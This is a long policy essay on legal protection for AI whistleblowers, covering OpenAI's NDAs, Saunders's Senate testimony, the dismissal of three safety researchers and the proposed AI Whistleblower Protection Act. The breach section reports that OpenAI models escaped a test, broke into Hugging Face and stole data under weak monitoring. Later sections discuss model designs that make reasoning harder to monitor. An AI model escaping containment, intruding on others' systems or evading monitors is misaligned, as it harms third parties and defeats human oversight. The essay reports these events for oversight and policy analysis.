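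Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto also represented the OpenAI whistleblowers. Its press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), presents the contracts' illegality as settled. The lawyers alleged that the non-disparagement clauses contained no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to give up the rewards the SEC pays for tips. If the allegations were accurate, the case under Rule 21F-17 was strong.

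Whistleblower Network News reports that the firm also cited the federal law on trade secrets. This was a weaker point, because an employer loses little by leaving the required notice out of its contracts.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had replied to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No penalty or other public action against OpenAI over these contracts has come to light since. The SEC does not normally announce its investigations, so it may have investigated and closed the matter without announcing it.

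Even a victory would have done little to protect someone who wanted to warn policymakers about model theft, because the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. A contract could comply with it and still forbid an engineer from telling a senator that hundreds of people could copy the company's model weights.

### Grassley's questions

Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, after his staff had spoken with OpenAI's staff twice in July and requested records. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance and confidentiality agreements, and requested copies of the new versions. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since the start of 2023, with the reason for each and its outcome. The answers might have shown what had happened to the complaint.

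He also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had granted it. If the contracts required consent, OpenAI should have had records of the requests. Many refusals would have been damning. An answer of none could have meant either that nobody had wanted to report anything or that nobody had dared to ask.

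Grassley set a deadline of 15 August, but neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published a reply from the company. In May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

### Saunders before the Senate

Saunders's testimony to the Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 is the clearest case of a former employee of an AI company telling Congress that its models could have been stolen. In his written testimony, he referred to "hundreds of other engineers" who could have taken them. At the hearing he said "employees", according to Hendrix's transcript, which would be a wider group. The written version is probably more careful. Neither version includes dates or an explanation of how the weaknesses worked.

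Under questioning, he said he thought they had lasted because OpenAI cared a great deal about what it called research velocity and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. Aschenbrenner had told Patel much the same, saying that OpenAI's leaders would call security their first priority but would not put serious resources into it when they had to choose. Their accounts support each other, though the two men worked on the same team and may have formed their opinions together.

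OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the *Times* that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. The hacker's failure to reach the models in 2023 is little evidence against Saunders's claim, which concerned engineers who already had access to the company's systems. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said in June 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm, but Saunders was thinking mainly of later models. He told the senators that companies needed to get security right first, so that nobody could steal a dangerous system before its developers had worked out what it could do.

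Whistleblower law did very little to protect him. He had resigned in February 2024, so OpenAI could not dismiss him, and he had not accused it of breaking any particular law. He risked losing his equity and being sued. OpenAI had mostly removed the first risk in May, when it backed down over the exit agreements. Otherwise, by testifying he could have lost all the shares he had earned.

He was still bound by confidentiality. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets would have been a poor defence, since he was speaking at a public hearing about something that may have been legal. His discretion protected him better, because he said that the controls were weak without saying how. OpenAI could hardly have sued him for revealing a secret without conceding that what he said was true.

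Other laws protect congressional witnesses in general. It is a federal crime to threaten someone to stop them testifying to Congress, but only prosecutors can bring such a case, and the offence does not obviously cover a company that cuts off a witness's benefits afterwards. California gives people near-complete immunity from defamation suits over what they say in legislative proceedings, and lets them ask a judge to dismiss a weak lawsuit over such statements early.

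An engineer still working at OpenAI would have had the same protection from a defamation suit for the same testimony, but she would have risked her job. Saunders asked the senators for a clear point of contact in government, staffed by people who understood the technology and could act on a report. He also wanted legal protection for employees who suspect that their company is endangering society, even if they don't suspect it of breaking the law.

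## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Two years after William Saunders asked senators to protect AI workers who raise the alarm, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. The company says Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang mishandled sensitive information. They call this a pretext and say OpenAI was punishing them for raising safety concerns and working closely with outside experts. No report suggests that any of them had gone privately to a regulator or lawmaker beforehand. Members of Congress got involved only after the news broke.

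### The breach, and the emails before it

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test, broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, and stole data from the company. According to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), Hugging Face had detected and disrupted the intrusion before OpenAI contacted the company.

Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say the company added no new safeguards. The *New York Times* saw the messages and reported on them in an article of 29 September, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesperson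 told the *Times* that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but needed to move faster on security. The *Times* did not name the two employees, and no report identifies them as any of the three researchers.

OpenAI has since supplied some evidence that closer monitoring might have stopped the breach, though the emails do not prove that it would have. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

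On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 members of Congress in demanding more information from OpenAI, according to his office's announcement, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). In the letter, posted on his office's website, they asked for a detailed account of the breach, including "any potential negligence". OpenAI's reply on 31 August described plans for closer monitoring and automated shutdown but did not include the logs, Reuters reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. The reply also did not mention the two employees' warnings, which the lawmakers cited from the *Times* when they wrote again in October.

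### The outside review

OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the breach. METR evaluates the risk that people will lose control of AI, and Redwood Research studies AI safety. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the review, and Balesni also worked on the company's investigation.

A *Wall Street Journal* article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of the friction inside the company over the scope of the review. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that the outsiders could not see OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help read the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal Slack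 and Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

METR's findings, published on 26 August, alarmed people well beyond the field, although the reviewers called the investigation brief. In a September letter, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access, and noted that the investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

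### A news story and a search for its source

The three researchers were also worried about the design of future models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025 Korbak, Balesni and Wang, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had helped write a paper calling on companies to preserve developers' ability to monitor models this way.

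By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt.

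On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused. But he acknowledged early that month that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to an AFP report in Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

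Within weeks OpenAI told employees it was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

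About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. AFP reported only that the news came out that day, so the dismissals may have happened slightly earlier. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

### What the two sides say

OpenAI gave its account in a public statement on 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), and in comments to reporters, including those in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. The researchers gave theirs in interviews, posts on X and an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

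| Subject | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in dealings with evaluators | A pretext to punish them for their safety work and outside contacts |
| Confidential information | They mishandled it outside established procedures | They never shared any with outsiders |
| Explanation to the three | An internal investigation confirmed the violations | Spoken reasons with few details, and nothing in writing |
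| Signal | OpenAI had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave it to her for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |
| Raising concerns | OpenAI does not dismiss people for it | Colleagues are now afraid to do it |

Both sides accept that the researchers talked to outsiders about safety, partly on Signal, and that Wang could see an executive's email. They disagree about what information the three passed on and whether they had permission. Nobody outside the company can judge this, because OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was.

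The researchers' letter is a little more cautious than their later statements. They wrote that they did not "believe" they had exceeded their job mandates, and that OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Korbak could therefore have acted in good faith and still have broken a rule. But if OpenAI was still working out its rules in August, it is less plausible that every policy the three allegedly broke was clear.

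Wang's case is the most puzzling. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email. According to her, messages from both accounts arrived in a single inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive within minutes and did not share its contents. The letter mentions rumours about a shared memo at board level, which the researchers say OpenAI never raised with them.

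Zvi concedes that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons for saying little in public. Describing a leaked design, for instance, would confirm that it exists. That does not explain why the company could not tell the three researchers in private what they had allegedly done, since they already knew whatever they were accused of disclosing. Zvi suggests that OpenAI may have learned to say less from Aschenbrenner's dismissal, because the explicit reasons it gave for firing him made it look worse when he repeated them.

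Some evidence weighs against the theory that OpenAI was punishing dissent. In July more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced AI. According to the researchers' letter, Wang was one of 394 OpenAI employees who signed. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Pachocki shared the researchers' worry about designs that nobody can monitor.

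Those examples are mostly about speech, but Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." If he is right about the reason he was given, a court might not need to find a hidden motive, but it would have to decide whether the law protects an employee who talks to an outside evaluator rather than a regulator or manager. Balesni's talks with a board member and an executive look more like an ordinary protected disclosure, if the danger he described is one the law covers. California's law for employees of AI developers is the statute most likely to apply to either man, since the proposed federal law has not passed. Greenblatt and METR's staff were in an even weaker position because they did not work for OpenAI.

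### Three requests, and OpenAI's answer

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, and posted it on X on 8 October. They did not ask for their jobs back. They asked the company to:

- Keep the promise that Sam Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- Avoid any development that would make its most advanced models harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring.
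- Reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with external safety organisations.

A day before the letter became public, an OpenAI research leader responded in a memo to staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Zvi pointed out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. He thought the company could win back trust only by making a sacrifice, and that clear rules on working with outsiders would be an early test.

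On the first request, OpenAI has done part of what it promised. On 9 October it said it was finalising agreements with independent assessors, according to dpa-AFX's *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026). Later that month it announced a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers had worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to drop METR, but it has not. METR said, though, that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Zvi's *AI #195*, published in November, described the company's new evaluators as only "somewhat embedded".

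Anthropic made a similar agreement with METR in October and was more specific about its limits. METR's staff get office space, hardware and access to internal tools, and Anthropic's employees should share information with them, except in categories the company considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. OpenAI suspected its researchers of discussing architectures. A rule like Anthropic's would have told Balesni and Korbak what they could not share and, if they had shared it anyway, would have made OpenAI's case much easier to check. After the dismissals, Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties, and that he wanted companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors.

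### The bug in the conference room

OpenAI has good reason to worry about spies among its own staff. On 30 September, its security team found a thumb-sized recording device plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations (Los Angeles Times, *Here’s what we know about the man*, 2026). He could get up to five years in prison (Yeni Şafak, *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*).

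Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan, a Saudi national, used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. His lawyer denies that he was working for a foreign power. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

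Other companies face the same threat. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. Reuters also reported that OpenAI staff had complained for years that too many people could see too much. The company kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access to it could read the details of many projects they did not work on. OpenAI says it holds its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls. Aschenbrenner had made a similar complaint in his 2023 memo, whose title Reuters gives as "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

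With that history, a company could reasonably take a hard line when details of a model's design appear in the press. Design ideas are easier to leak than weights, because an engineer can explain an idea in a few messages, while the weights are a very large file. Disappearing messages also destroy the evidence that would show whether the sender is guilty. Korbak had an approved way to reach Greenblatt on Slack but chose to use Signal as well. If OpenAI does not enforce its rules against well-meaning employees, it will have a harder time enforcing them against spies, because spies will also claim good intentions.

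This is a strong argument for having such rules and for investigating leaks, but it offers little evidence about whether these three people broke them. Alfozan is not accused of any connection with safety research. OpenAI's investigators had examined the researchers' phones several days before the security team found the bug, so the discovery cannot have prompted the inquiry. Nobody has publicly accused the three of helping a competitor or a foreign government. They say they had no reason to leak the Astra story, because it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

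Phone inspections may discourage employees from writing to policymakers, because an investigator looking for chats with Greenblatt could also find messages to a senator's office or a regulator. OpenAI could reduce this problem by having an outside lawyer examine the phones and pass on only the messages relevant to the leak, but no report describes this precaution.

### The letter from twenty House Democrats

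Casar responded to the first reports of the dismissals on 1 October by saying that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", as Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reported. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November.

The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. That question could matter more than the others to someone thinking of writing to Congress, because OpenAI could not easily call a legislator an unauthorised evaluator without starting a larger argument. The lawmakers wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. From Constantin's account of the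 request, it is unclear whether "safety information" would include trade secrets, which OpenAI would be most likely to refuse to cover.

The lawmakers also cited the *Times* on the emails about weak monitoring, and asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. That request may have come too late, since OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its pause in training and evaluating those models had ended on 1 October.

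OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December. No lawsuit by the three researchers has come to light either, though they may still be deciding whether to file one. The letter's signatories were in the minority party and could not force the company to answer, but their party, the Democrats, will soon control the House committees. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026) names Jamie Raskin as the incoming chair of the Judiciary Committee, which can issue subpoenas. A committee could take the answers in private, and OpenAI would then have trouble arguing that it must stay silent to protect its designs.

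### Jacob Coxon, who resigned first

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, avoided the risk of dismissal by resigning before he spoke. He left Anthropic in September, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face breach came out, and told the *Journal* that the report had shocked him. He warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance that their products would wipe out humanity, and accused both of his former employers of playing with people's lives, according to AFP. His warning spread widely and drew lawmakers' attention. The chief executives of both companies then endorsed "pacing" advanced AI research, an idea Wang had named and promoted from inside OpenAI.

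Coxon has probably also testified. CBS News links to a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" who repeated an AI warning in testimony, but the video's title doesn't name the witness or the body he testified to. Zvi reported that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity, so he may have been less exposed than most to the financial pressure that OpenAI's old exit agreements put on departing staff.

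Resignation worked for Coxon partly because his warning was about the direction of the whole industry, and he could give it without revealing a confidential document. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI at about the time of the dismissals, similarly criticised the company's general attitude to risk. The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives had a narrower warning about how the company was monitoring particular models in ongoing tests. They could only have known this as employees, and if they had resigned to tell Congress, they could not have reported whether the company then fixed the problem.

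## The proposed federal law: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

When two OpenAI employees warned their executives about weak monitoring in 2026, there was no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House) had been before Congress since May 2025. It would prohibit employers from punishing people who report certain dangers and violations involving AI to regulators, members of Congress or their own managers. The ten-page bill takes most of its mechanisms from older aviation and finance statutes. Neither chamber had passed it by 6 December 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though the next Congress may well start from the same text.

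### What people could report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is any security failure that could let a person, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. A report can qualify even if nobody has stolen anything, so William Saunders's account of engineers who could have taken GPT-4 would probably be covered.

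The word "emerging" limits the bill to systems whose performance, complexity or autonomy is at least comparable to the state of the art at the time of the lapse. GPT-4 was among the best models in the world when Saunders worked at OpenAI. An engineer who found the same weakness around a two-year-old model would have a harder time arguing that the bill covered it, even if a thief could still do damage with that model. The bill does not explain how to judge the state of the art.

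The definition also covers systems, meaning software and tools that run on machine learning, but does not mention the knowledge needed to build them. In his memo, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned about the theft of both model weights and the key ideas behind the models. The weights easily fit the definition, but an employer could argue that ideas posted on a staff forum are not a "system", even though a competitor may want them most.

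A containment failure would count as a vulnerability only if the escaped model ended up somewhere that a person could take it.

Everything else has to qualify as an AI violation, which the bill defines in two parts. The first is any violation of federal law, including regulations, that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI or happens in the course of it. That would include lying to investors about a model's security, and someone other than the employer may have broken the law. The second is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This part is meant for dangers that break no law, which the signatories of the 2024 open letter had complained about.

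### Who could report, and to whom

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work for an AI company, because it defines an "employer" as anyone in commerce who pays the person for work. A nurse who told a regulator that her hospital was ignoring dangerous errors in its diagnostic software would have the same protection as an engineer at OpenAI. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), an article on the law firm directory Legal 500, describes those protected more narrowly, as people who work for AI companies.

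The bill's definition of an artificial system excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, and this exception could cause disputes. A company might claim it for a chatbot built into its office software. The worker could answer that the bill's separate definition of artificial intelligence includes techniques such as machine learning, whatever product contains them.

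She could take her information to:

- the Attorney General or the appropriate regulatory official
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- her supervisor, or someone else working for the employer who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or deal with the problem.

She could also testify or help in an official investigation. It is less clear whether the bill covers reports to company directors, who oversee a company but do not obviously work for it. Aschenbrenner and Mikita Balesni both say they took concerns to board members. A court would probably protect such reports, because it would make little sense to protect a report to a middle manager but not one to the people in charge of him. A few more words in the bill would settle the question.

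The employer may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass the person, or otherwise discriminate against them in the terms of their work. The ban also covers "post-employment" terms, a protection that would have helped OpenAI's former staff in 2024, when the company's exit papers put equity they had already earned at risk. But the person must have acted lawfully, so someone who broke into a colleague's account for evidence could lose protection.

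The bill overrides any contract or company policy that would waive an employee's rights under it, and any agreement that would require her to go through private arbitration before using its remedies. Many technology companies put arbitration clauses in their employment contracts, and arbitration would keep a dispute about model security out of public view.

### Bringing a claim

An employee who faced retaliation would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The complaint would follow the procedure in the federal aviation whistleblower statute, including its contributing-factor test. The department would have to notify the employer and everyone else named in the complaint, so a previously anonymous whistleblower would lose that anonymity.

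An employee would probably have 90 days from the retaliation to file a complaint with the Labor Department, which she must do before she can sue. The bill sets no deadline of its own for this complaint, but it adopts the rules of the aviation procedure with only narrow exceptions, and that procedure normally allows 90 days. Legal 500 and *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the bill by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), both give the time limit as six years, the latter with qualifications, but that limit applies only to lawsuits in federal court.

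The mismatch seems to come from copying. The bill's limits on lawsuits match those in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 finance law, almost word for word. Dodd-Frank lets a whistleblower go straight to court, so a six-year limit makes sense there. The AI bill applies the same limit to a process that begins at the Labor Department. Complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also begin there, but Congress gave them a separate filing deadline, now 180 days.

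Suppose the bill were law and a company fired an engineer on 1 March, two weeks after she told a senator that contractors could copy its newest model. She would have until 30 May to file a complaint with the Labor Department. If she filed on 15 May, investigators would look for the elements of retaliation, and under the aviation procedure they could order the company to reinstate her while it contested their findings. If the department had issued no final decision by 11 November, 180 days later, and she had not delayed the case in bad faith, she could take it to a federal district court and ask for a jury. If she had instead read that she had six years to complain and waited until the summer to see a lawyer, she would probably lose her claim unless a judge excused the delay.

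The bill's deadline for lawsuits is unclear. The text bars an action brought more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the important facts. Under a literal reading, a claim expires when either limit runs out, so someone who knows immediately why she lost her job has three years to sue. Gitau and colleagues read the deadline as the later of the two. The next clause gives their reading some support, because it bars every action after ten years and would be pointless if six were always the maximum.

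The burden of proof is a more serious problem. The bill applies the aviation statute's burdens to Labor Department complaints but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not repeat them for lawsuits. A judge could therefore require an employee who sues to meet the usual test for "because of", which means proving that the company would have kept her if she had not made the report. Gitau and colleagues credit the bill with the contributing-factor test without distinguishing between complaints and lawsuits. An engineer with good evidence of mixed motives might do better to stay at the Labor Department, even if it is slow. Copying a sentence from Sarbanes-Oxley into the bill would apply the same burdens in court.

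### Four reports, tested against the text

The Act would most clearly protect an engineer who tells a senator that most of her company's staff can copy the weights of its newest model. She is an employee, she has reported a lapse that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art system, and a senator is a member of Congress. She would not have to show that the company broke a law or that a theft would endanger anyone, and a reasonable belief would be enough even if it was mistaken.

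Her employer might still sue her, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets would not cover a report of a lapse that broke no law, and the bill adds no immunity. She could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, or that a confidentiality contract cannot override her rights under the bill. She would have a fair chance of success, but she would need a lawyer.

Protection is much less certain for someone who reports a weakness in a product's filters to the same senator. Getting round the filters doesn't give anyone the model itself, so the report has to concern an AI violation. If a tester finds that a chatbot reliably gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and her managers decide to release it anyway, she can reasonably call that a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Shane Jones's reports about Microsoft's image generator would have been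 harder to fit into this category, because Microsoft could have argued that its meetings with him and its stronger filters were an appropriate response.

He might have done better today under the first half of the definition. Since May 2025, the Take It Down Act has made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. A tester who reported that people were using her company's image generator for this purpose could argue that she was reporting violations of federal law committed during the use of AI, even though only the users had broken the law.

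The bill does not clearly protect an employee who tells an outside evaluator, whatever the subject, because evaluators are not regulators and are not on the bill's list. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his contact with the evaluator METR, could have tried to argue that METR's staff were "working for" OpenAI with authority to investigate. That argument might succeed for an evaluator who works under contract in the company's office, but it weakens as the evaluator becomes more independent. The same difficulty could affect the industry accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to use independent external auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An employee who spoke frankly to one of those auditors might have no protection under the bill.

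The bill does not protect reports to journalists, even after every official has ignored the problem. An engineer who wrote to a senator and later spoke to a newspaper would have some protection, because the company could not lawfully dismiss her for the letter. In a Labor Department case, the company would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the interview alone. A company that had always dismissed people for unauthorised interviews could probably show this.

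### What double back pay is worth

An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. How severely the double back pay would penalize an employer depends on whether it includes equity.

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of an engineer at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Suppose that half is equity, that the engineer is out of work for two years and that the shares keep their value. She has lost $1,114,000, half in cash and half in shares. Before interest and legal costs, the possible awards are:

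| How the court treats the lost equity | Award |
|---|---|
| Ignores it, and doubles the cash | $1,114,000 |
| Doubles the cash, and adds the equity once as compensation | $1,671,000 |
| Counts it as back pay, and doubles everything | $2,228,000 |

In the first row, the doubling only replaces the equity, so the engineer ends up with exactly what she would have earned and the company pays no more than it would have anyway. If equity made up 57 percent of her pay, she would end up about $156,000 short even after the doubling.

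It is uncertain how a court would treat equity under the bill. Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let an employee recover it, but they call the case law sparse and contested, and cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a California court held that stock options were not wages. They want the bill to name equity as part of back pay. This small amendment would matter most to senior staff, who have the most equity and usually know the most.

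They go too far in suggesting, without a calculation, that the present remedies might cover only 20 to 30 percent of the harm. That figure could be right for someone who lost several years of unvested shares in a company whose value was rising fast. For the engineer above, even the worst row covers all of the harm. But she would probably not stay unemployed for two years, and courts usually reduce a dismissed worker's back pay by what she earns elsewhere. If a competitor hired her after three months at the same salary, she would get double back pay for only those three months.

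The amounts are also trivial for the company. Gitau and colleagues mention a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, and $2.2 million is less than 0.04 percent of that. If Congress wants to deter retaliation as well as compensate for it, the equity amendment will not be enough. Gitau and colleagues propose a civil penalty of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also propose criminal penalties for managers who knowingly retaliate, with up to a year in prison in ordinary cases. The revenue penalty is the stronger idea, because prosecutors would rarely be able to prove a manager's intent, and even Gitau and colleagues don't expect many prosecutions.

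### The case for amending it

Gitau and colleagues wrote their analysis in July 2026 for AIWI, which advises AI insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a research and policy group. They want Congress to pass the bill. Most of the amendments they propose respond to something that has already happened to an AI worker.

They first object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". The rest of the clause comes from the law for federal employees, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger regardless of how anyone responded to it. They argue that the extra words would make a whistleblower establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and would let an employer defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The double burden is lighter than they imply, since a reasonable belief is enough on both points. But they miss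 what may be the worst effect, which is that an employee's first warning may have no protection. If a tester discovers a danger in the morning and tells her supervisor that afternoon, the company has not yet had time to respond, so there may be no failure to report. She would then have to wait until the company had failed to act before she could safely report the danger.

Congress should remove the phrase. One argument for keeping it is that it stops people from suing over risks the company has already fixed. That is a fair concern, but the words "substantial and specific" already prevent most of those lawsuits, and a fixed danger is hard to describe as a present one.

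The bill's limitation to federal law is more understandable. But California, New York and other states have passed AI laws faster than Congress, so the bill might not protect an employee who reports that her company broke a state safety law. Gitau and colleagues would add violations of state AI laws. They also want the bill to name state regulators as recipients, though the current text may already include them, because it refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" while Sarbanes-Oxley specifies a "federal" one. Employers could object that federal officials would have to interpret fifty states' laws, but the department would only have to decide whether the employee reasonably believed a law had been broken.

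A worker on an H-1B visa can generally stay in the country for 60 days after a dismissal, but the bill would let her into court only after 180. Gitau and colleagues would treat withdrawing sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation. Borrowing from the POWER Act, an earlier proposal for immigrant workers, they would also have the Department of Homeland Security grant credible complainants work authorisation and up to two years' protection from removal, renewable while their complaints were pending. This would help many AI researchers a great deal, but it would make the bill partly an immigration bill and might lose it Republican votes. Employers would also point out that they have a legal duty to tell the government when a sponsored worker leaves, so Congress would have to word the ban to allow for that.

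The amendment on gag clauses would be easier to pass, and it addresses the sponsors' stated reason for the bill. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) criticizes AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements for discouraging reports to the government. Grassley made the same complaint in Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector*, where he called such agreements "a violation of free speech". The bill does not forbid companies to write these agreements. A court would refuse to enforce one against an employee who had made a protected report, but that does not help an employee who believes the agreement is binding and therefore never reports.

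Gitau and colleagues would make it unlawful to impede a protected report. Their model is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which anonymous OpenAI staff invoked in 2024. Companies already add a sentence to their contracts to comply with the SEC rule, and could extend it to cover reports to Congress and other agencies at almost no cost.

The amendment would protect someone who went to the press after an official or internal report had not led to adequate action. It would also protect someone who went to the press and reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that official channels would be futile. It would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues say that protecting direct disclosure to the public would have no precedent in the United States. That is true of most private employees, but federal law has protected some government workers who went to the press, including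 an air marshal whose case reached the Supreme Court in 2015.

The objection is that an engineer could publish an unfixed flaw because she thought the regulator was slow. "Futile" can be read very broadly, and AI does not yet have a specialist federal regulator whose answer she could be expected to wait for. It might be wiser to protect public warnings that a danger exists, like the one Saunders gave the Senate, but not the disclosure of technical details.

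Some of the other amendments concern what happens around a report:

- A colleague who helps someone prepare a report would have protection of her own. The present text covers helping an official investigation, but not helping a fellow employee gather access logs.
- An employee could refuse an order that she reasonably believed would break federal law or a state AI law. This would not have helped OpenAI staff who objected to running tests without better monitoring unless a law required the monitoring.
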